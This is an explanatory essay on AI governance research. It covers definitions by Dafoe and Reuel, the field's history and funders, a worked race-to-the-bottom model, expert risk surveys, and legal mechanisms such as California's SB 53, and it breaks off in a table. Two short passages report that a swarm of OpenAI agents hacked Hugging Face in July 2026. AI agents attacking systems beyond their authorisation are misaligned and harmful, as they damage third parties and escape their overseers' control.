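# AI governance as a research field, and the gap between technical and policy communities

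## What is AI governance research, and where did it come from?

AI governance is the set of processes, rules, norms and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes laws and regulators, as well as a company's internal rule on when to release a model. AI governance research studies these arrangements and proposes better ones. The field draws on political science, law, economics, philosophy and computer science, and it took its present name around 2018.

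### Two definitions

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines the field by the problem of "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that best ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. Each qualifier narrows the field. "Advanced" means substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than the systems of 2018. "Global" points to harms that cross borders, and "beneficially" puts a goal into the definition. A study of how a city council buys software to detect benefit fraud would be at the edge of this field or outside it. Dafoe acknowledges that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks because he wrote it for scholars, officials and philanthropists who prioritize them, and because markets are less likely to deal with them.

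*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses the term for any structures and processes that determine how decisions about AI are "made, implemented and enforced". This definition doesn't specify a goal, a level of capability or a place, so it covers the council's fraud software. It also covers bad governance, such as a ministry approving surveillance tools in secret. Unlike Dafoe's formula, it includes enforcement, which means that somebody checks whether a developer complied and can act if it did not.

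Reuel and colleagues also count work in computer science, engineering and mathematics as part of the field. They call this part technical AI governance and define it as technical analysis and tools that support the *effective* governance of AI. The word "effective" restores a little of the goal to the definition, although they take no position on whether the policies they discuss are desirable.

The two definitions are closer than they look. In the slides for a talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) defined governance descriptively as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, which nearly matches the later definition. The slides also gave a normative definition, under which good governance is usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Dafoe (2022) kept both the descriptive and normative parts in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of a handbook,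 and stressed that governance is much more than what governments do. The remaining difference is mostly over which AI deserves attention.

### Neighbouring fields

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding security holes in software. An AI safety researcher asks whether training can make the model refuse to attack systems its user has no permission to access. An AI ethics researcher asks whether it is fair for hospitals with old software to bear a risk that others profit from. A governance researcher asks whether legally requiring companies to let outsiders test such models before release would reduce the harm, and who could enforce the requirement. A policymaker has to decide whether to vote for a particular bill as drafted.

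The border between AI safety and AI governance is less clear than the example suggests. In Dafoe's agenda, safety covers the technical questions of how AI is built, and governance covers the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Reuel and colleagues similarly say that technical AI governance does not aim directly at making a system safer, but they make an exception for safety measures that also support governance. For example, a model that resists malicious modification gives a regulator an option that would not otherwise exist. The same engineering work can therefore count as safety or governance, depending on its purpose.

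The difficulty with ethics is more social. Some scholars describe a conflict between schools of AI ethics and the part of AI safety that worries about human extinction. In a 2022 chapter, Dafoe calls that framing unhelpful and often misplaced, arguing that the scholarship and policy work needed for different risks overlap considerably. His argument is about what the two groups could share, not how much they do work together, which can be measured separately.

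Policymaking, unlike research, produces decisions, but some work also falls between the two. Dafoe's 2019 slides list "policy" as a separate area of work that translates long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. They give the example of the "windfall clause", under which AI companies would agree in advance to share out profits above some enormous threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. Researchers can draft such a clause and study whether company law permits it, but only a company can decide to sign it.

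### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. For large language models, engineers commonly estimate it as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data comes to about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can work it out before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$, so this example would fall just short. The weakness is plain enough.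 Compute is an input, and it gives only a rough idea of what the model can do.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of a system's abilities or behaviour, such as giving a model a hundred hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. A *standard* is a written specification of how to do something, such as how to run and document that test. Bodies like the International Organization for Standardization publish standards, which are not binding unless a law or contract refers to them. An *audit* is an examination, usually by an outsider, of whether a company or system meets a standard or lives up to a claim. An auditor may run evaluations but will also read records and question staff. Reuel and colleagues distinguish the two abilities this work depends on, assessment (finding out what a system is like) and verification (finding out whether its developer's claims about it are true).

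A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law enforces. The promises about safety testing that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 are the usual example.

### The strands before 2018

Several groups were working on AI governance before they shared a name for it, and they mostly had different systems in mind.

One group came from the study of long-term risk. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that machines far more capable than humans could be catastrophic, and Dafoe recommends it in his agenda as a rich overview of the field's issues. Another group, of computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists, studied software that was already scoring job applicants and criminal defendants. They held workshops on fairness and accountability in machine learning starting in 2014, and a conference in February 2018. Meanwhile, legal scholars were writing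 about liability for robots and about data protection, and diplomats in Geneva began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014.

Security studies gave the field a precedent in the attempts after 1945 to put nuclear technology under international control. Dafoe said in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that many in his group had read closely about these attempts. The American planners looked for the intrinsically dangerous steps in the nuclear cycle, so that an international body could control the sites where those steps took place and leave the rest alone. Dafoe doubted that this method would work for AI, because an AI agent built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one with little change. He also said that AI is worth much more to the economy than nuclear energy, which makes the incentive to develop it far stronger.

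The long-term-risk group had called its subject "AI strategy". Dafoe told Wiblin that the field was about two years behind AI safety. He guessed that this was because AI researchers were likely to see the problem right away, while social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology.

He finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and presented it at Stanford in January 2018. The university's announcement of the talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), already included the problem statement that he later published. But "AI governance" was then also the name of just one of three research clusters, the one concerned with which global arrangements to work towards. In the version of 27 August 2018, that cluster was renamed "ideal governance", and "AI governance" was the name of the field.

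The agenda's abstract describes scholarly attention to the AI revolution as "negligible". That is hard to reconcile with the fairness and accountability literature, unless one counts only work on advanced AI, as Dafoe roughly did. His document is not the origin of everything now called AI governance research.

### Centres, think tanks and government institutes

In May 2018 Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI had almost a dozen people. It left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Two institutes with an interest in AI had opened at Cambridge in 2012 and 2016. The AI Now Institute opened in New York in 2017 and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018, both closer to the ethics and accountability strand. Georgetown University founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. *The Oxford Handbook of AI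 Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, collects much of this scholarship, and Dafoe's chapter comes directly before one on AI's challenges for society and ethics.

Governments entered the field later, with Britain setting up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the United States announcing one the same month. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. The British institute in particular hired machine-learning researchers to test frontier models itself, so that ministers no longer had to rely entirely on what companies told them.

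### Who pays for the work

Philanthropists fund a large share of the work outside governments and companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, gives these figures for the largest funders. They cover AI safety broadly, including governance, and many are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
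| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

The billion dollars in the top row overstates Coefficient Giving's AI funding because it covers catastrophic risks in general, and *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* shows that Coefficient Giving also funds work on risks other than AI. Even so, funding is strikingly concentrated, as Coefficient Giving's $409 million in 2025 was more than twice the sum of every other 2025 figure in the bulletin. An earlier version from July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the area for a long time.

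Nobody publishes a funding total for AI governance alone, but typical grant sizes are easier to find. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered grants of roughly $200,000 to $2 million a year for work on technical governance, policy, law and international coordination.

AI governance researchers advise on regulating AI companies, so they have reason to care where their money comes from. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies. According to Manifund, it announced in October 2026 that by default it would donate the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect. These precautions are sensible, but they don't reduce the field's dependence on one dominant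 funder's view of which problems matter.

A different group of donors backs work closer to the older fairness and accountability strand. In October 2025, Omidyar Network (2025) announced Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative of ten American foundations whose interests include labour, democracy, education and the arts. At least one of these foundations also funds work on AI safety. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the Packard Foundation as a member, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 in grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from around the world discuss the risks of AI.

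### The technical and policy communities

The technical community is made up of people who build, test or study AI systems in companies, universities or government institutes. The policy community includes legislators, officials and their staff, and the lawyers, analysts and advocates who work with them. Membership depends on the work a person does, so one employer can have members of both. An AI company has engineers and a policy team, and the British institute has people who test models and people who write for ministers.

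Some people have belonged to both the technical and policy communities from the start. In his agenda, Dafoe singles out Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who now runs the AI company Anthropic, for thanks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has 33 authors, including staff of the AI companies Hugging Face and Cohere, academics, and analysts from think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, began work that spans both communities in the summer of 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two key outside organisations after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

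Harvard's school of public policy now has a laboratory for such people. The Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* describes a group led by Stephen Casper, a computer scientist on the school's faculty, and Anka Reuel, the joint lead author of *Open Problems*. One of its projects, the AI Observatory, collected 85,633 turns of conversation between people and AI systems from datasets whose contributors had consented. The researchers then applied the method Anthropic uses for its reports on how people use AI, and found that it would have filtered out 48% of the conversations. Company reports therefore make AI use look more work-related than it is, and officials had no independent figures to compare them with.

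## What questions does a governance research agenda ask?

Dafoe's 2018 research agenda sorts the open questions in AI governance into three groups. The "technical landscape" covers what AI could do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. "AI politics" covers what companies, governments and publics want, and how they compete or cooperate to get it. "Ideal governance" covers the arrangements people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe compares the work to building a city, which needs people who know the price and strength of steel, people who deal with quarrels between developers and residents, and people who draw the master plan.

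### The technical landscape

The first question is whether AI will improve in many areas at once. This could happen if a bottleneck is removed. Suppose progress depends on data, computing power and algorithms, and is limited by whichever is weakest. If a laboratory has plenty of data and computing power but poor algorithms, a better algorithm lets it use all the spare capacity at once. Dafoe calls that spare capacity an "overhang". He points out that if progress is this sudden, studying the order in which abilities will arrive is of little use.

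If AI progress is uneven, the order in which abilities arrive matters a lot, and so does what each one does. Does the ability help attackers more than defenders? Does it make destruction easy, even for people who gain nothing from destroying things? Does whoever gets the ability first have a reason to use it quickly?

The agenda also asks how much computing power, talent, data, insight and money each company and country has, and whether anyone can predict performance from these inputs. According to an appendix, a good subject for a forecast should track something important, leave no room for argument about whether it happened, and have odds not too far from even, since forecasters learn little from events they were all sure about. "Will any model solve 80% of these hacking exercises by December?" might meet these criteria, while "Will AI be dangerous by 2030?" does not.

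Another question is how much safety costs. Dafoe asks for a "safety production function", the relation between what developers put in (money, computing power, testing time and so on) and how safe the resulting system is. He groups existing opinions by how much they expect safety to add to the cost of developing a system. People who think safety is easy expect 1–10%, a middle group expects 10–100%, and pessimists expect more than 100%. The middle group also disagrees about a political question, whether developers will have enough incentive to spend the money. Some think companies already do, and others think they will after a few accidents. A third view is that the world will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons, and a fourth is that the pursuit of profit and power will win out over safety.

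### AI politics

On domestic politics, the agenda asks which technologies shift power towards rulers and which towards citizens. Dictators have historically needed soldiers willing to fire on a crowd, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. But software could help scattered voters act together. Dafoe imagines an American who promises to vote for a third party if 40% of the electorate promises the same.

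Questions of political economy concern who gets the money from AI. Will a few firms capture most of the value AI creates? Can a country like Canada keep the returns on its research funding, or will its researchers leave for Silicon Valley? If governments tax AI companies to pay for retraining, will the companies move somewhere with lower taxes?

Dafoe thinks international security may matter most. He asks when a state would start treating AI research as a military secret, what might set off a race between countries, and how they could get out of one.

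### Ideal governance

The first questions in this group are about values, including what different publics, elites and AI researchers want from AI and how to settle conflicts between them. Dafoe sees a tension between the principles of security and autonomy. An institution strong enough to shut down a dangerous project anywhere would provide security but reduce autonomy.

This leads to the questions about institutions, such as how the world can give a body this much power without a tyrant or a majority capturing it. Countries have partial answers, such as elections, independent courts and federalism, and Dafoe recommends recruiting the political scientists who study them rather than reinventing their work. He also asks for a "positive vision", a simple and attractive account of what everyone would gain from cooperating. He admits that the questions about institutions are the least developed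 of the three groups, both in his document and among the people working on AI governance.

### Why the answers depend on one another

In the announcement of Dafoe's Stanford talk, CISAC phrased the third question as what to work towards "given" an understanding of the other two. The third depends on the others because the kind of governance needed depends on facts such as how much safety costs. If making a system safe costs 5% extra, ordinary regulation and companies' fear of lawsuits might be enough. If it doubles the cost and being first is worth a fortune, a government would need much stronger powers to make companies give up that fortune.

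Policy questions also shape technical ones. Two rival states will sign a treaty only if each can check on the other, and neither wants to hand over its technical secrets. Dafoe therefore asks whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors could examine the objectives without learning much about the capabilities. Even so, later work often follows Dafoe in starting with the technical side. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, begins with the technical parameters.

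### The race to build AI first

The question of how to avoid a race in which developers sacrifice safety belongs to all three groups. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically.

In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Each chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

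Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If $\mu$ is 10, teams can differ by up to ten points in skill, but dropping every precaution gains a team only one point.

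Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$. The price is that in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the price balance when

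$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with 1 as the upper limit for $s$.

Take two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$. Each chooses $s = 1/2$, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team learns its own capability, $x$, but not its rival's, the equilibrium becomes $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, which is $x/2$ in this example. Weak teams take fewer precautions because they know they are probably behind. The more capable team still wins. Its capability, the higher of two random draws, averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

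If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs to move only fast enough to deter the runner-up. Say team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. A can choose a safety level of 0.3, the size of its lead, because B could then overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is 1/3, which again gives a 67% chance of disaster.

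The formulas give these chances of disaster for other values:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Skill range $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners in that situation and a weak team seldom beats four others.

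More surprisingly, having less information is never worse in this model, and it is usually better. That is awkward for a field that spends much of its time finding out what AI models can do and telling people. But it isn't a good argument against evaluations. Secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement would need, as Armstrong and colleagues note, and AI companies can already learn a good deal about a rival's released model by using it.

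The model omits several factors that the paper acknowledges, including unequal enmity, vague knowledge of rivals and teams that adjust as they go. It also leaves out harm to the public, counting a disaster only as a loss to the teams. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that a system may have to be safe in some respects to be useful in the real world, which would weaken the trade-off. Participants also raised the idea of adding a government regulator.

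Suppose we add a regulator to the simplest case, and the law requires $s$ to be at least 0.8. Both teams in the first example would then lower $s$ to 0.8 and no further, and the risk would fall from 50% to 20%. This works only if the regulator can measure $s$, and nobody can yet give a frontier model a safety score of that kind.

### The race in Dafoe's terms

The symbols in the model correspond to questions in the agenda. The technical group covers how much a developer gains by cutting corners ($\mu$) and whether an outsider could detect this.

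The political group asks who the teams are, how hostile they are and how far apart. In the version of the model where everyone knows everything, a smaller lead means less safety. Dafoe treats the idea that close races are more dangerous as plausible but unsettled, and cites an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. He also lists six conditions that would make an international agreement on AI more likely:

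- Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing.
- They trust each other in other matters.
- They agree on what compliance means.
- They can verify it quickly and in public.
- Neither loses much if the other cheats.
- Neither has much reason to cheat.

In 2018 he thought AI did badly on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first, if both sides came to see the danger, and about the second, because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with relations between rivals in earlier arms races.

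In discussing ideal governance, he describes four possible international bodies. The weakest would only write safety standards, which he considers feasible and almost certainly worth doing. The next would also check compliance and authorize states to punish violations. A third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would have a monopoly on developing the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for nuclear materials in 1946. That would end the race by reducing the number of teams to one, but the outcome would then depend on who controlled the monopoly. A promise to share the benefits is a gentler remedy that works by lowering $e$.

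### What has happened since 2018

Some of the agenda's questions now have answers. Dafoe wrote that AI could not yet solve simple common-sense puzzles such as Winograd schemas, which ask, for example, what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Language models now solve these easily. They also translate, write computer code and pass law exams, so many abilities did come as a bundle, although they took several years to arrive and remain uneven.

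He also asked whether AI research would stay open. At the leading companies, it has not. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how much computing power it had used. The European Union has also brought the question of how to measure the inputs to AI into law by setting a threshold for training compute.

Other questions have become more pressing. The good relations with China that Dafoe counted on did not last. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called an agreement between the two countries "a dim prospect". Events are also testing the view that companies will take safety seriously after a few accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which was the sort of recoverable accident this view relies on. It is too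 early to say whether the hack's effect on companies' incentives will last.

### Agendas that choose differently

In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues set out ten priorities on behalf of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that plans to keep reassessing AI's effects for a century. Like Dafoe, they think the coming decades could matter as much as the industrial revolution. But they discuss research, policy and practice together, and consider AI's present effects on people as well as its distant ones. They also want more scientific study of how existing models behave.

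Barnett and Scher (2025) are narrower than Dafoe. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless development stops. Their agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sorts its questions by four possible futures:

- Countries build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI development, and later use it.
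- The United States runs a national project to get there first and control what others do.
- Governments regulate lightly, much as they do now.
- States hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

Barnett and Scher consider the risk unacceptable in every case except the first. Dafoe asks what the world should build, while Barnett and Scher already have an answer and mainly want to know how to build it. Their questions are therefore more concrete, but less useful to a reader who does not share their forecast.

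Economists put more emphasis on growth, innovation and the distribution of income. Each has its own heading in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, which names nine challenges, including safety. Dafoe's agenda covers jobs and inequality together in a couple of pages of its section on domestic politics. Narrower agendas include the list of technical problems by Reuel and colleagues and the Singapore Consensus of 2025 on safety research.

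An agenda's headings show what its writers think matters and who they hope will do the work, but the headings are weak evidence of what experts in general would prioritize.

### How AI experts rank the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put that question to 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

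The experts considered 24 categories of risk, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Each person rated only the categories they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios, one in which the world carries on as it is now and one in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

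These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

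Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Even with pragmatic efforts, all 24 stayed at 5% or more. Racing had one of the largest reductions, which suggests experts think something can be done about it. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts higher has more room to fall.

The experts considered users and the general public the most exposed to these risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

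The order of the five risks means very little because only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the first from the last. The percentages also need careful interpretation because "catastrophic" covers both a million deaths and a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, which is a much lower threshold. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and may well worry more than other people. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament gave far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they were estimating the chance of about 800 million deaths.

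The ranking also depended on the question. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralization of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth when ranked by severity.

For someone choosing a research topic, the biggest gap in the Delphi study is that Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks anyone can do something about. Dafoe tells researchers to look for questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and the study deals with importance. A severe risk can still be a poor topic for the next paper if hundreds of people are already working on it or nobody knows where to start.

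### What foreign policy experts expect

Brandt and Segal's survey in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* is closer to Dafoe's political questions. Between April and June 2026, they asked members of the Council on Foreign Relations and partner institutes what they expected to happen by 2035. Of the 362 responses, 237 covered every section.

The respondents mostly agreed about governance. More than 80% rated its coherence in the lower half of a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 32. Only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

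The foreign policy experts disagreed about how many actors will be able to build frontier models, with 46% saying two or three, 54% saying dozens, and few people in between. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Brandt and Segal suggest that the split may reflect a technical disagreement about whether the best models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power. If so, the experts are more divided over a question from the technical landscape than over any question about foreign policy.

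In the race model, the two camps disagree about $n$, the number of teams. Dozens of teams would usually make the race more dangerous, but having only two or three concentrates power, which the Delphi experts ranked almost as high as weapons. A policy that reduces one of these dangers can easily increase the other, and 43% of Brandt and Segal's respondents thought that even a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities.

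The sample is lopsided, since 84% of those who gave their details were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. In the full results, more than 70% thought that an accident *or* a binding treaty would make governance more coherent if it happened. CFR's summary wrongly says that more than 70% see a serious accident as the likeliest trigger for change, but this headline finding doesn't show which event they consider more likely.

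### Does a focus on extreme risks bias the agenda?

Critics often object that agendas like Dafoe's draw attention away from harm that is already happening. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of extinction suits technology companies and holds back regulation of present harms. For a research agenda, the worry is that its focus determines which questions it includes. Dafoe's agenda includes questions about how inequality would affect democracy and world politics, but gives much less attention to how someone who loses a benefit claim because of a faulty program could appeal.

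Dafoe says that his focus on extreme risks does not mean they are likely or the most important. His reasons for studying risks more than benefits are that the market neglects risks, anticipating them is urgent, and people dislike losses. His only reason for putting extreme risks ahead of moderate ones is that his readers already do so.

That reason is candid, but it can't persuade anyone outside that readership. The other three reasons don't make up for this, because they also apply to many moderate harms. For example, the market does little for people accused of fraud because of a faulty detector, and they care about their losses too.

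The Delphi results give some support to Dafoe's focus. Racing, weapons and the centralization of power were prominent in his agenda, and seven years later a panel of a wider range of specialists, including people who work on AI ethics, rated them among the most severe risks. But the scale gives higher ratings to larger harms, so it was always likely to favour the kind of risk he had chosen. His focus is easier to defend as one community's declared choice than as a description of the whole field. Dafoe seems to agree, since he calls his document "an introduction, not the introduction".

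## How are the problems divided by actor and by mechanism?

Dafoe's three groups of questions help researchers plan their work but do not specify who should act on the answers. Dividing the field by actor and by mechanism is more useful for that purpose. An actor is a body whose decisions affect AI, such as a developer or a government. A mechanism is a way for one actor to change another's conduct, such as passing a law or refusing to sell it chips.

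### Maas's map of 2023

In *Advanced AI governance*, the legal scholar Maas sorts the literature by purpose. Problem-clarifying work examines what there is to govern, for example by tracing which companies make the chips AI depends on. Option-identifying work identifies actors who could intervene and the tools they have. Prescriptive work proposes policies, such as requiring a licence to train very large models.

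Maas calls an actor "key" if its decisions significantly affect how advanced AI turns out, either directly or through other actors. A "lever" is a tool that a key actor can use, and a "pathway" is a way for someone else to influence how the key actor uses it. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML can refuse to sell a machine, which is a lever. The Dutch government can forbid the sale, which is both a pathway for influencing ASML and one of the government's own levers. Regulation therefore appears in Maas's lists of both levers and pathways, and the word "mechanism" covers both.

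The review lists policy proposals without ranking them. Maas warned that it captured at best 70% of the work on many questions and would soon be out of date.

He was right about the second point. The review describes the European Union's AI Act as a proposal, but it became law in 2024. It also lists an EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Maas's figures for the graphics processor market, 62% for Intel and 20% for Nvidia, make sense only if one counts the simple graphics chips in ordinary computers. Nvidia already dominated the market for chips that train AI models.

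The list omits government AI institutes and independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, because they were too new. American states have since passed laws on frontier developers, and state attorneys general have begun to sue those developers. More research now covers what to do after something has gone wrong. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that existing policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies, governments and others would coordinate if prevention failed.

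### How each mechanism works

A legal duty attaches a penalty to something an actor does or fails to do. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Brookings, the framework must include independent assessments and describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A duty like this works only if someone can tell when a company has broken it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Duties also fail when a case falls outside the law's definitions.

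Liability lets a company choose its own precautions, then makes it pay for the harm it causes. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT, on grounds including negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). In a negligence case, the court needs to know what caused the harm and what precautions were reasonable. Liability is weak when nobody can prove the cause, when the harm is spread so thinly that no one has much reason to sue, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. Insurers can help by charging careless companies more, but they base prices on past losses, of which frontier AI has few.

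Disclosure works by prompting its readers to act. A customer may switch to another company, or an official may investigate. For this to happen, the company has to know what happened, and the reader has to understand it and be able to act. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). CalMatters (2025) reported that members of the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and that companies may have trade secrets removed before legislators see them. Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it makes, and no law sets a minimum for those, it has a reason to make fewer. California seems vulnerable to this problem because, according to the Cal OES website,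 developers must submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

Standards describe good practice for companies and give auditors something to check. Auditors need access to records, staff and often the model itself, which raises technical problems. A company can meet a bad standard without becoming any safer, and an auditor who depends on the company for access or fees may not check thoroughly.

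Controls on inputs apply before anyone has built an AI system. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them, so a government that controls sales of either can slow a rival down or attach conditions to the sale. It needs to know who holds the chips and, for some purposes, what they are running. Buyers can get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them in another country or finding ways to use fewer. Maas's historical cases include a discouraging example from the Cold War, when American officials struggled to update export controls on powerful computers as hardware improved.

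Norms and voluntary commitments depend on reputation and on the expectation that others will do the same. They need observers who can tell whether a company has kept its word, and they are most likely to fail when keeping it is expensive. Maas's examples from outside AI include Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track users across the web. Compliance was voluntary, and most websites ignored the request.

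### Actors and mechanisms in 2026

Each cell gives an example of how a mechanism binds an actor or how the actor can use it. Measures marked "proposed" are ideas from the research literature.

| Actor | Legal duties | Liability and insurance | Disclosure | Standards and audits | Control of inputs | Norms and voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Publish a safety framework (SB 53) | California's suit against OpenAI | Report critical incidents within 15 days (SB 53) | Invite outsiders to review an incident | Protect unreleased models from theft | Company policies on when to withhold a model |
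| Cloud and chip suppliers | EU cybersecurity rules for cloud providers | Customers' claims for breach of contract | Report serious cyber incidents (EU) | Security certificates (ISO/IEC 27001) | US export licences; performance caps on chips (proposed) | Terms of use that forbid attacks |
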